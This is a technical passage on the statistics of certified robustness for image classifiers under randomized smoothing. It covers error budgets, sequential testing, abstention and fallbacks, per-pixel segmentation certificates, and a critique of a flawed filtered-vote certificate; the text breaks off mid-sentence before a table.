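For example, ten unanimous votes have probability q¹⁰ under q, so at α = 0.001 the bound is 0.001^(1/10) ≈ 0.501. This is just high enough for CERTIFY to return a class, with a radius of 0.003σ.

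The bound usually fails with probability less than α, as Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. It never exceeds α^(1/n), so it cannot overstate a true probability above that limit, which is 0.93 for 100 votes and α = 0.001. Voráček gives a randomized version that draws one extra random number W between 0 and 1 and fails with probability exactly α for every p. Its radii are larger, especially when the votes are nearly unanimous. However, after n unanimous votes it sets p_A to (α/W)^(1/n), so it reports an unlimited radius whenever W falls below α. The failure probability α already covers these cases, provided that nobody redraws W to get a better result.

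The bound also relies on CERTIFY drawing a fresh second batch of votes. CERTIFY usually picks the class from 100 votes, then computes the bound from 100,000 new ones. If it reused the first batch for the bound, and two classes each had very nearly half the probability, either could lead by chance, and the probability of a falsely high bound would rise from α to nearly 2α.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, point out that confidence intervals for the class probabilities do not certify anything by themselves, because the true top two classes are unknown. They bound p_A and p_B separately instead of setting p_B = 1 − p_A. This requires dividing α between the two bounds, which loosens each only slightly. In Voráček's test on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, separate bounds raised the average radius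 from 0.50 to 0.61, and it hardly mattered how he divided α. The gain is larger than one would expect from Cohen and colleagues' remark that a single rival class usually takes most of the remaining votes.

### The test in PREDICT

PREDICT has to establish only which class leads, so it can work with far fewer votes. If the top two classes have n_A and n_B votes, and N = n_A + n_B, its p-value is

2 · P(Bin(N, 1/2) ≥ n_A),

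capped at 1. The factor of 2 reflects the fact that either class could have come out ahead. When all N votes agree, the p-value is 2^(1−N), so PREDICT cannot return any class with fewer than 1 + log₂(1/α) votes. That means 11 votes for α = 0.001 and 31 for α = 10⁻⁹.

When the votes disagree, a smaller α requires a bigger lead. If 100 votes go to two classes, the leader needs 67 of them at α = 0.001 and 81 at α = 10⁻⁹. Lowering α in PREDICT therefore means either taking more votes or abstaining more often.

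### What a small α costs

For CERTIFY the cost is a shorter radius. With n unanimous votes, p_A = α^(1/n), and the largest radius that the routine can report is R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). In multiples of σ:

| Unanimous votes | α = 10⁻³ | α = 10⁻⁹ | α = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 2.04 | 1.83 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 2.87 | 2.70 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 3.53 | 3.39 |

When the votes are unanimous, making α a trillion times smaller shortens the radius by 11 percent with 100,000 votes and by almost two thirds with 100. α enters only through its logarithm, since 1 − p_A is roughly ln(1/α)/n when n is large. A count that is not unanimous behaves similarly. In the worked example with σ = 0.5 and about 99,100 votes out of 100,000, lowering α from 0.001 to 10⁻⁹ reduces the radius from 1.16 to 1.15. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet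 was not very sensitive to α.

The number of votes limits the certified radius much more than α does. At α = 0.001, a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and a radius of 5σ takes about 24 million. Researchers conventionally report certificates at α = 0.001, but there is no reason to keep that value in a safety proof when lowering it to 10⁻⁹ reduces the radius so little.

### Error spent once and error spent at every call

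Whether a certificate computed by CERTIFY before deployment is true does not change with use, so its α_c enters the bound once, however often the system relies on it. PREDICT draws new noise each time it runs, so every call adds its own α_p. If a program certifies inputs as they arrive, every call to CERTIFY likewise adds its own α_c.

Storing many certificates increases the one-time sampling error term in the bound. If the proof needs all m certificates to be true, the union bound limits the probability that any is false to mα, so the designer must compute each one with error probability α/m to keep the total at α. For 50,000 images and a total of 0.001, each certificate can have an error probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸. With 100,000 votes, this reduces the largest radius from 3.81σ to 3.57σ. If each certificate instead had an error probability of 0.001, as many as 50 could be false on average.

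A proof about one decision can sometimes avoid dividing the error budget among all m stored certificates. If the choice of reference image is independent of the noise that CERTIFY drew, the certificate in use is false with probability at most α, however many others are stored. An attacker who can search the stored certificates for a false one breaks that independence, and the proof must then cover all m certificates.

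A claim about the fraction of true certificates is also cheaper than a claim about all of them. Let Y be the number of images in a test set of size m for which CERTIFY returned the correct label and a radius above r. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the fraction of images on which g really is correct and constant within r is at least

(1/(1 − α)) · (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)).

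The reported certified accuracy of 49 percent at radius 0.5 on 500 ImageNet images becomes at least 48 percent when sampling error is included, with α and ρ both at 0.001. This bound applies to the test set as a whole, so a designer cannot use it to determine whether the certificate for one particular stop sign is true.

A proof can add the one-time and run-time terms if both refer to the same g, the designer fixed the list of certificates and the number of calls beforehand, and the run-time noise is fresh. The sum then bounds the probability, assessed before the procedure begins, that anything fails, counting both the noise drawn during verification and the noise drawn in operation. Voráček notes that a confidence interval offers no guarantee about an individual estimate once it has been computed, and the same is true of a certificate already in storage.

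The two errors in the sum also differ in practice. A false certificate shared by 10,000 cars gives all of them the same fault on every trip, whereas a wrong class that PREDICT returns through bad luck causes one mistake in one car. A fleet operator would do better to report α_c and α_p separately, stating that, with confidence 1 − α_c, each call errs with probability at most α_p. The proof about the whole program must then account for how the second term grows over an operating period.

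The run-time term can often be far smaller than α_p without extra votes. PREDICT's guarantee covers inputs on which two classes are almost tied, but if the certificate is true, most of the ball is away from such ties. With 100 votes and α_p = 0.001, PREDICT can return a class other than c only if c receives at most 33 votes. In the worked example, the shifted-probability bound puts c's vote share at 0.63 or more at a distance of 1.0 from the reference input. The probability of 33 or fewer votes is then below 2 × 10⁻⁹, and at a distance of 0.5 it is below 10⁻⁴⁰. So a designer who stores p_A along with the radius, and limits the premise to distance 1.0 instead of 1.16, can use a run-time term of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per call instead of 0.001. This term does not include abstentions, which will still be common near distance 1.0.

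### Choosing after seeing the certificates

Proposition 2 requires the base network, noise level and input to be fixed before CERTIFY draws its noise. Developers can easily break this condition without noticing, for example by certifying an image with 20 different seeds and keeping the largest radius. Each run has a failure probability of up to 0.001, so the chance that at least one of the 20 certificates is false can reach 2 percent, and the largest radius is the most likely to be overstated. Trying 20 values of σ or 20 checkpoints (versions of a network saved during training) and keeping the best certificate has the same effect.

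The easiest fix is to use any votes to choose σ, the checkpoint and the other settings, then discard those votes and run CERTIFY once with fresh noise. The final certificate's error probability is still at most α, because the settings were fixed before the fresh noise was drawn. Alternatively, the developer can run all K candidates at α/K each. All K certificates then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α, so the developer can pick the best. For K = 20 and 100,000 votes, this lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.72σ. K must count every run, including any that were deleted because their radius was too small.

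Reusing a seed causes a less visible version of the problem. If a team certifies every checkpoint with seed 0 and keeps the changes that improve the results, the final network has adapted to one list of noise vectors, so running CERTIFY again with seed 0 is not a fresh test. The team should draw a new seed after freezing the network.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* gives a procedure for certifying runs of a control system. Before sampling, the user fixes the event to certify, the noise levels, the controller, the fallback rule and the stopping rule. Choosing the event after seeing the samples requires a bound that holds for all the candidate events at once.

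### Adding votes until the test passes

Suppose 100,000 votes leave p_A just short of the value needed. It is tempting to draw another 100,000 and compute the bound again, but the first attempt has already used up α. Two attempts can fail with probability up to 2α. A program that checks the ordinary bound after every vote and never gives up is worse still. If a class has a true probability of exactly one half, such a program will eventually certify it with certainty, because random fluctuations in the count keep crossing the threshold. (Retrying after an abstention spends error in the same way.)

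One repair is to plan the attempts in advance and divide α among them. Horváth and colleagues did this in 2022 with stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 votes, each run at α/4, and stopped at the first stage that succeeded. An even split wastes part of α on stages that the program seldom reaches. It also requires a fixed number of stages, so the program has to give up if the last one fails.

Voráček replaces the stages with a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each vote, that all contain the true probability simultaneously except with probability α. The program can then stop after any vote, for any reason. His simpler construction computes a Clopper–Pearson interval only when the number of votes reaches 2, 4, 8 and so on, and gives the k-th interval an error of α/(k(k + 1)). These errors sum to α over infinitely many intervals, and the most recent interval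 remains valid between computations.

The other construction is a betting game. For each candidate probability p, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on every vote. A vote for the class pays 1/p per unit staked on it, and a vote for any other class pays 1/(1 − p). If p is the true probability, the game is fair and the gambler's average wealth stays at 1 whatever the strategy. By Ville's inequality, a standard result about fair games, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The program can therefore rule out any p for which the gambler's wealth has reached 1/α.

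After t votes, H of them for the class, the strategy bets a share q̂ = (H + 1/2)/(t + 1) of the wealth on that class and the rest on the other classes. Since q̂ does not depend on p, the program can test every candidate value of p with the same votes, and it finds the ends of the remaining interval by a simple search. After 100,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.001, this method certifies a radius of 3.65σ, compared with 3.81σ for a number of votes fixed in advance. The radius is smaller because the method allows sampling to stop at any time.

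In exchange, easy decisions end early. Voráček measured the average number of votes needed to decide whether an image can be certified at a given radius, on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and α = 0.001:

| Radius to decide | Four stages at α/4 | Union-bound sequence | Betting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

The betting sequence used 40 to 73 percent fewer votes than the four stages, and 17 to 47 percent fewer with a retrained network. At radius 0.5 in the first experiment, a decision took about 0.05 seconds. The reduction in votes applies to decisions about one radius fixed in advance. The program that certifies inputs on arrival makes this kind of decision, since it only checks whether R exceeds r. The reduction doesn't help a designer who wants the largest possible radius.

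Anytime-valid methods of this kind have since spread to neighbouring fields, but they differ in how much they can certify. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates explanations of how networks work internally, warns that ordinary intervals fail when researchers check results after 100, 500 and 1,000 trials to decide whether to continue. It corrects for this by allowing an error of 6δ/(π²n²) at the n-th look, where δ is the total allowed, and applying Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages. This method is also valid for votes, but after 100,000 unanimous votes at δ = 0.001 it would certify only 2.24σ, because Hoeffding's inequality, unlike the betting sequence, doesn't take into account the low variance of a nearly unanimous vote.

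*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses e-values, which generalize the gambler's wealth. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. The hypothesis can concern the probability of an event given everything that happened before it, which allows observations to depend on each other, as they do when a controller moves through the world. This generality is unnecessary for votes on one fixed input, because they are independent.

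Other recent work reduces the number of votes needed in other ways. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) partitions the classes to obtain intervals with exact coverage, and combines them with a radius that accounts for how quickly the network's output can change. *RRISE* lists earlier methods that give ambiguous inputs more votes than easy ones, and others that reuse information from certifying a related network. Using a preliminary batch to choose the number of votes for an input keeps α valid as long as the final bound uses only fresh votes.

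### Certifying every pixel of an image

A driving system may need segmentation, which labels each pixel of an image, for example as road, pedestrian or sky, instead of giving the whole image one label. A single input then requires a very large number of certificates. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) uses street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, which have 1,024 by 2,048 pixels. Running CERTIFY on each of these 2.1 million pixels at α = 0.001 gives a union bound of about 2,100 on the probability that at least one certificate is wrong, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

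Certifying all pixels jointly, with the complete labelling as one class, would need only one test, but a single unstable pixel then changes the class and no labelling has a majority. Certifying each pixel separately and reporting the smallest radius has a similar weakness, because one abstention makes the whole image fail. In a simulation with 100 components, one less reliable than the rest, the joint method failed almost as soon as noise was added, and the pixel-by-pixel method failed once it could no longer certify the less reliable component.

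The algorithm of Fischer and colleagues, SegCertify, lets individual pixels abstain. It sets a threshold τ of at least one half and gives a pixel a label only if it can establish that the leading class has a vote share above τ. All certified pixels then share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ). The steps are:

1. Run the segmentation network on n₀ noisy copies of the image and guess a class for each pixel.
2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies and count the votes for each guess.
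3. For each pixel, compute the p-value of the hypothesis that its share is at most τ.
4. Apply a correction for multiple tests at total error α, and abstain on every pixel that does not pass.

All pixels use the same noisy images, so their errors are dependent, but the union bound still holds. For N pixels, the Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be at most α/N. Holm's correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on until one fails. It has the same bound on total error and passes at least as many pixels. In simulations, its advantage over Bonferroni grew with N.

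Even with millions of tests, the number of votes needed per pixel is manageable. At α = 0.001, the strictest level for a Cityscapes image is about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. A pixel with n unanimous votes has a p-value of τⁿ, so it needs 75 votes to pass at τ = 0.75 and 419 at τ = 0.95. With 300 votes, a unanimous pixel passes at τ = 0.93 but fails at 0.94. This fits the experiment by Fischer and colleagues, in which certified accuracy at 300 votes declined slowly up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed.

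On 100 Cityscapes images processed at half resolution, with σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 and 100 votes, SegCertify labelled 88 percent of pixels correctly and abstained on 6 percent. The base network, run once, labelled 89 percent correctly, and a network trained without noise labelled 96 percent correctly. SegCertify took 76 seconds per image instead of 0.4. The radius was 0.17, measured over the whole image. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing one value by 43 levels out of 255 uses the whole radius, and changing every value by one level is a change of 9.8, far beyond it. Raising the radius to 0.82 took 500 votes and 230 seconds at quarter resolution, and accuracy fell to 77 percent with 20 percent of pixels abstaining.

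Other data were harder. On Pascal Context, a set of varied photographs with 59 classes, the best certified accuracy was 55 percent, compared with 77 percent for the best single-scale network trained without noise. On ShapeNet, where networks label 2,048 points on an object's surface, one network reached 78 percent with 16 percent abstentions at τ = 0.75. At τ = 0.99 it fell to 39 percent with 60 percent abstentions, and each object took more than eight minutes.

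A safety proof that uses SegCertify should state its premise more weakly than the published theorem. The theorem's proof shows only that the same class stays in the lead within the radius, whereas the theorem states that the thresholded model gives the same label everywhere there. A pixel's top class can have a share of 0.76 at x but little more than one half near the edge of the ball, where a model with τ = 0.75 abstains. For a perturbed image, the deployed program therefore guarantees either the original label or an abstention. If the system runs SegCertify again on that image, the second run adds its own α to the bound.

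Some proofs can tolerate a few mislabeled pixels. Fischer and colleagues show that a different correction can bound the probability of k or more false labels, which allows looser tests and fewer abstentions. The postcondition then becomes "fewer than k of the returned labels are false", and the rest of the proof must hold under that weaker guarantee. A proof about braking for a pedestrian who covers 5,000 pixels might still hold, but one about a rule triggered by any single pixel would not.

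*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) gains more by using the fact that an attacker must attack all the pixels' labels with one perturbation. This doesn't help if every pixel's certificate is a ball around the same image, because a perturbation that leaves one ball also leaves every smaller one. The method therefore smooths each region's labels with weak noise nearby and strong noise far away. An attack on labels at the left of the image then has to use most of its budget there, leaving less for the right. An optimisation program finds the smallest number of labels that must survive any perturbation within the budget. The resulting premise gives the number of surviving labels but not which ones, and the deployed system has to use the same region-by-region noise.

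## How abstention enters the bound

An abstention never counts as an error under α, so a program that abstained on every call would satisfy the guarantees for PREDICT and CERTIFY. A car at a junction still has to act when its classifier abstains. The bound for the whole system therefore needs a term for abstention, and that term can be much larger than α.

### Answering and being wrong

Proposition 1 gives an upper bound of α on the joint probability that PREDICT returns a class and that the class is not g(x). The bound does not apply to the conditional probability that the class is wrong given that PREDICT returns one, which can be close to one half for a single input.

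Suppose f classifies 50.1 percent of noisy copies of x as A and the other 49.9 percent as B, so g(x) = A. With 100 votes and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns a class only if that class gets at least 67 votes. The exact binomial probability of this is 0.00047 for A and 0.00041 for B. PREDICT therefore abstains on more than 99.9 percent of calls and returns the wrong class on 0.04 percent, well below the 0.1 percent that α allows. But when it does return a class, that class is wrong 46 percent of the time.

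The conditional probability in the proof of Proposition 1 is the chance that the lead passes the test given that a wrong class leads, not the reverse. In the example, B leads slightly less than half the time, and when it does, its lead passes with probability about 0.0009.

If PREDICT answers with probability at least a on some input, then the error rate among its answers on that input is at most α/a. This bound stays close to α when a is close to 1. Near a tie between the top two classes, a can be as small as α, so the bound can reach 1, which makes it useless.

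### Retrying until the program answers

To avoid abstentions, a programmer might call PREDICT repeatedly until it returns a class. On the input above, this takes about 1,140 calls on average and returns the wrong class with probability 0.46, even though each call satisfies Proposition 1.

Limiting the number of attempts restores a bound. By the union bound, a loop of at most k attempts returns a wrong class with probability at most kα, so the programmer has to run each attempt at α/k to keep this bound at α.

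If time allows for retries, it is better used for one longer call. Five attempts with 100 votes each, run at α = 0.0002, succeed only if one class gets at least 69 votes in a single batch. One call with 500 votes at α = 0.001 succeeds if the leading class gets at least 288 votes, or 58 percent.

Software that processes video can retry without an explicit loop. If it waits for the first frame on which PREDICT returns a class, every frame is an attempt. At 30 frames per second and α = 0.001, the bound kα passes 1 within 34 seconds.

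### The fallback

Suppose the program acts on the class when PREDICT returns one and otherwise runs a fallback, such as slowing down. Suppose also that acting on g(x) is safe. A call can then fail only if PREDICT returns a class other than g(x), or if PREDICT abstains and the fallback fails. The union bound gives

P(the call fails) ≤ α_p + P(PREDICT abstains and the fallback fails).

If the proof relies on a stored certificate to establish what g(x) is, α_c is added once, as before.

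The last term is also a joint probability, and multiplying abstention and failure rates averaged over many inputs can underestimate it, because the inputs that are hard for PREDICT may also be hard for the fallback. Suppose PREDICT abstains on 12 percent of inputs and the fallback fails on 1 percent. The product is 0.12 percent, but if fog causes both the abstentions and the fallback's failures, the true figure could be as high as 1 percent, the smaller of the two rates. For one fixed input, multiplication is correct as long as the fallback does not reuse PREDICT's votes, because PREDICT draws fresh noise.

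Abstention is fairly rare on ordinary data. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues found that PREDICT abstained on 12 percent of images with 100 votes, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000. Going from 100 to 10,000 votes raised the share of correct answers from 65 to 69 percent and the share of wrong labels from 23 to 30 percent, so the newly answered images were mostly ones that g gets wrong. A designer who adds votes to reduce abstentions should therefore expect many of the new answers to be wrong labels, which α does not cover.

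These rates apply to photographs that nobody has tampered with. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can make PREDICT abstain at a high rate without leaving the certified ball. The attacker looks for a perturbation slightly shorter than R that leaves c_A with just over half the votes and a rival with just under half. The certificate still holds because g still returns c_A, but PREDICT cannot establish this with 100 votes, so it abstains about 999 times in 1,000. Taking more votes shrinks the region where the attack works, but no fixed number eliminates it.

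A particular network may have no such perturbation, but the certificate does not rule one out. A safety proof against an attacker therefore cannot use the 12 percent, or any other rate measured on ordinary images. It has to assume that PREDICT may abstain every time. If the fallback fails with probability at most φ on every input that the attacker can produce, then

P(the call fails) ≤ α_p + φ,

and the abstention rate no longer appears. In other words, the fallback has to be safe even if the system uses it on every call.

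This excludes several natural fallbacks. Running the base network f once is a bad choice, because an attacker who can force an abstention then needs only to fool f, the network that smoothing was supposed to protect. Returning the leading class is no better near a tie, where that class is wrong almost half the time. Keeping the previous frame's answer may be safe for one frame but dangerous after a hundred. Braking is safe at many junctions, but an attacker who can force abstentions could use it to make cars brake dangerously on a motorway. φ must cover repeated use of whichever action the designer chooses, and the smoothing certificate does not help prove that bound.

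### The radius within which the program answers

A designer without a fallback of that quality needs the stronger premise that the program returns c rather than abstaining. Cohen and colleagues suggest but do not prove a variant of their theorem in which the leading class keeps a margin over its rivals. The shifted-probability bound provides such a variant.

Let m be the number of votes out of n that guarantees an answer, which is 67 for n = 100 and α = 0.001. The figure comes from the case of two classes, but it is enough with any number of them. If c has 67 votes, the runner-up has at most 33, and a weaker runner-up only makes the test easier to pass. If each vote goes to c with probability at least q, then PREDICT fails to return c with probability at most P(Bin(n, q) ≤ m − 1). This probability falls as q rises, so the designer can choose an acceptable level β_a and solve for the smallest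 share that meets it:

P(Bin(n, q*) ≤ m − 1) = β_a.

By the shifted-probability bound, c's share stays at or above q* as long as the distance from the reference input is at most

R_a = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q*)).

Call this the answering radius. The certified radius is the same expression with q* replaced by one half, so R_a is always smaller.

Take p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5 again. PREDICT avoids returning a wrong class, except with probability α_p, out to 1.16. Whether it returns anything is another matter. These are exact binomial tails for 100 votes, under the least favourable base network:

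| Distance from x₀ | Least vote share of c | Largest probability of not returning c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.0007 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

So PREDICT is guaranteed to abstain on no more than about one call in a thousand only out to a radius of roughly 0.74, where c still has 80 percent of the votes. (For β_a = 0.001 exactly, q* is 0.797 and R_a is 0.748.) The guarantee weakens quickly beyond that. At a radius of 0.9, where c has 70 percent of the votes, PREDICT may abstain on more than one call in five.

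More votes recover most of the lost distance:

| Votes | Votes the leader needs | q* for β_a = 0.001 | R_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 0.797 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 553 | 0.601 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 5,166 | 0.532 | 1.12 |

The last row is expensive, since 10,000 votes took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per image. A thousand votes probably suit most systems better.

Within R_a, the premise is that the program returns c except with probability at most α_c + β_a. No separate α_p is necessary, because β_a covers every way of not returning c, including returning a wrong class. The fallback then has no effect on the bound within R_a. Between R_a and R, the earlier inequality applies and the fallback has to be safe.

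Lowering α_p from 0.001 to 10⁻⁹ raises the required count from 67 to 81 votes out of 100 and shortens the answering radius from 0.75 to 0.51. A designer can instead drop the test and always return the leading class. The program then returns c whenever c gets at least 51 of 100 votes, which happens in all but one call in a thousand at distances up to about 0.96. For a system with no safe fallback, this is the better program within that distance. Beyond it, near a tie, the program may return a wrong class half the time, whereas PREDICT would have abstained.

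The program that certifies inputs on arrival loses more. It returns a class only if the certified radius at the received input exceeds r, the largest perturbation in the threat model. Moving the input by r can reduce that radius by as much as r, because Φ⁻¹ of the vote share falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The program is therefore guaranteed to keep answering under attack only if the clean input has a radius above 2r, plus a small allowance for sampling error. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the program would answer correctly on about 46 percent of clean test images, the share with the right label and a radius of at least 0.5. It would be guaranteed to keep doing so under attack on only about 37 percent, the share with the right label and a radius of at least 1.0.

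### Discarding single votes

So far the program has used every vote and abstained, if at all, at the end. Other programs first discard noisy copies that look implausible or on which the network's confidence is low, then take the majority among the rest. The idea is that uncertain votes are mostly wrong, so removing them should raise the leading class's share of the vote and enlarge the radius.

*AuditVotes* (2025) proposes this for graph neural networks, which classify linked items, and extends it to images with Gaussian noise. Its filter keeps a vote only if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. Theorem 2 then applies the usual radius formula to the vote shares among the retained copies. The paper calls the gain a "free lunch" and claims that the result holds for any filter that depends only on the noisy image.

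*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, published by Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar in September 2026, shows that the theorem is false. For a centre x, let s_y(x) be the probability that a noisy copy passes the filter and gets label y, and let ζ(x) be the probability that it passes the filter. Label y's share of the retained votes is then s_y(x)/ζ(x). The shifted-probability bound applies to the numerator, which is the Gaussian probability of a fixed region of input space. But the denominator also changes when x moves, so bounding the numerator alone does not bound the ratio.

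The counterexample has one input value and σ = 1. The filter keeps a noisy copy z if the network's confidence is above 0.9. This happens when z is below −1, where the label is 0, or above 1, where the label is 1. At x = −0.1, a noisy copy falls below −1 with probability Φ(−0.9) = 0.184 and above 1 with probability Φ(−1.1) = 0.136. Label 0 therefore gets 57.6 percent of the retained votes, and the formula gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.19. By symmetry, however, the two labels tie at x = 0, only 0.1 away. At x = 0.01, which is inside the claimed radius, the filtered vote returns label 1.

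The gap can be much wider. If the two regions move out to −3 and 3 and x is at −0.7, about 1.1 percent of the copies pass the filter. Of those, 99 percent get label 0, so the formula gives a radius of 2.33, but the true boundary is still at zero, 0.7 away. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any share between one half and 1, some filter produces that share at an input arbitrarily close to a boundary. So without more information about the filter, the retained shares and σ cannot certify any positive radius.

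The same gap seems to affect the graph certificate in *AuditVotes*. Its proof takes the ratio of a noisy graph's probabilities under two starting graphs, given that the noisy graph passes the filter, and treats it as equal to the ratio without the filter. Conditioning divides each probability by the retention probability for that starting graph, and the two retention probabilities cancel only if they are equal. Khilji and colleagues audit only the image theorem, so the graph version still needs checking.

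### Counting the discarded votes

The repair leaves the filtered classifier as it is and changes only the calculation of its certificate. Dividing every s_y by the same ζ does not change their order, so the class with the largest share is also the class with the largest joint probability s_y. That order can be certified directly. If L_A is a lower bound on s_A at x and U_B is an upper bound on s_y for every other label, then the filtered classifier returns A everywhere within

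R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(L_A) − Φ⁻¹(U_B)).

The proof applies the shifted-probability bound to each region separately, so neither L_A nor U_B has to exceed one half. In the counterexample, the formula gives (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1, the exact distance to the boundary. For the system that discards nine copies in ten and gives one class 90 percent of the rest, L_A is 0.09 and U_B is 0.01. With σ = 0.5, the radius is therefore 0.25 instead of the unsupported 0.64.

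Earlier work had already accounted for the discarded votes. In *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues put a denoiser in front of an existing network and added a rejector for the noisy copies on which the network was still unsure. They treated rejection as one more output of the base network and certified with two probabilities: that a copy gets label A, and that it either gets A or is rejected. Subtracting the second from 1 gives an upper bound on the probability of each rival label. On CIFAR-10, they reported considerably better accuracy on unperturbed images without losing accuracy under attack, especially at medium and large σ.

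Khilji and colleagues combine this bound with direct counts of the rivals:

1. Draw n₀ noisy copies, apply the filter, and take the label with the most retained votes as a guess.
2. Draw n fresh copies. Count the retained votes for each label and the rejected copies.
3. With n as the denominator, compute a lower bound L_A for the guess and an upper bound for each rival.
4. Compute a lower bound on the probability that a copy either gets the guessed label or fails the filter, and subtract it from 1. Let U_B be the smaller of this number and the largest upper bound from step 3.
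5. If L_A exceeds U_B, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The two lower bounds and the group of upper bounds are each allowed a third of the permitted error α_c, so the certificate is false with probability at most α_c. Rejected copies count toward n, which must be fixed in advance. A program that keeps drawing until it has a set number of retained copies needs different confidence bounds.

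At run time, PREDICT only has to determine which label leads. Given the number of copies the filter retains, their labels follow the retained shares, so the ordinary test on retained votes is valid. But with fewer votes, the leading label needs a larger share of them. If 35 of 100 copies pass the filter, one label needs 28 of the 35, or 80 percent, compared with 67 percent when all 100 pass. An attacker can also try to force an abstention by moving the input to where the filter discards nearly all copies, without bringing the labels close to a tie.

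### Filters that keep the usual formula

Retained shares may go into the ordinary formula for one class of filters, those whose set of passing inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Khilji and colleagues prove that the Gaussian comparison still holds for these filters, because a Gaussian cut down to a convex set shifts no more than the full one when the centre moves. For example, a rule that keeps only noisy images with all their pixel values between 0 and 1 accepts a convex set. But on a large image with σ = 0.5, practically no noisy copy would satisfy that rule.

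There is no reason to expect the set of inputs that a confidence filter retains to be convex. Networks are usually confident in several separate regions, one or more per class, and unsure in between, as in the counterexample. The substituted radius can also be false when the retained set is connected, as the paper shows with an L-shaped region. For a deep network, nobody has a practical way to check that the retained set is convex.

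Designers can repair implausible noisy copies instead of discarding them. A fixed denoiser, or a rule that clips pixel values, is part of f if the program applies it to every copy, and the original theorem covers any f. The other half of *AuditVotes*, which adds and removes links in each noisy graph before classifying it, is sound for this reason.

Some filters that are not convex still permit a radius from retained shares, though by a different formula. The condition is that the retained copies are no more spread out in any direction than the original noise, wherever the centre lies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, is then at most d²/(2σ²) between the retained distributions at two centres a distance d apart. If the top two labels have shares p and q, they cannot tie until this divergence reaches −ln(1 − p − q + 2√(pq)), so the label is fixed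 within

R = σ√(−2 ln(1 − p − q + 2√(pq))).

For shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this radius is 1.01σ, compared with the 1.28σ that the ordinary formula would give. The designer has to prove the condition on spread for every centre in the ball, not just measure the spread at x. The Rényi divergences, a related family of measures, give somewhat larger radii from the same condition.

### Tests on trained networks

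Khilji and colleagues tested the image filter released with *AuditVotes*, using its own CIFAR-10 network, σ = 0.25 and a confidence threshold of 0.9. Each image received 10,000 estimation votes at an error level of 0.001. They also ran it on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set built to resemble the original. These are the percentages of images with the right label and a radius above 0.5:

| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
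|---|---|---|
| Shares among retained votes (unsound) | 60.1 | 44.1 |
| Joint probabilities, same filter | 32.0 | 17.5 |
| No filter | 39.2 | 24.0 |

The apparent gain from filtering came from an accounting error. With a valid certificate, the filter made the results worse, because it discarded about half of the votes on CIFAR-10 and about two thirds on CIFAR-10.1. Even on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, the filter lowered accuracy from 78.7 to 76.0 percent.

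An unproven formula may still give true radii, so the researchers looked for violations. They chose 128 CIFAR-10.1 images by a rule that did not depend on the network, and searched for perturbations shorter than the claimed radius that changed the filtered vote. They found such perturbations for 12 images and confirmed each with 250,000 fresh noisy copies of both the original and the perturbed image, at a total error probability of 0.001 for the whole set. In one case, the formula gave a radius of at least 0.37 for an image that the filtered classifier labelled "cat", where "cat" led "bird" by 88 percentage points among the retained votes. A perturbation of length 0.32 put "bird" ahead by 29 points. Nine of the 12 images were among the 80 that the classifier had labelled correctly with a positive radius. The search can miss violations, so 12 is a minimum for these 128 images, and it is not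 an estimate for other data.

Such a certificate would enter a proof with a failure index of 0.001, although that figure had nothing to do with the real chance that the certificate was false. Lowering α or drawing more votes would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Another experiment used a filter designed to satisfy the condition on spread. It projects each noisy image onto one fixed direction and keeps it only if the result lies in either of two narrow bands, both within σ of a fixed point. The retained values along that direction span at most 2σ, so their standard deviation cannot exceed σ, and the noise in all other directions is unaffected. The researchers selected the direction on CIFAR-10 training images and then tested the filter on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.2, another replacement test set. The table gives the number of images certified with the right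 label:
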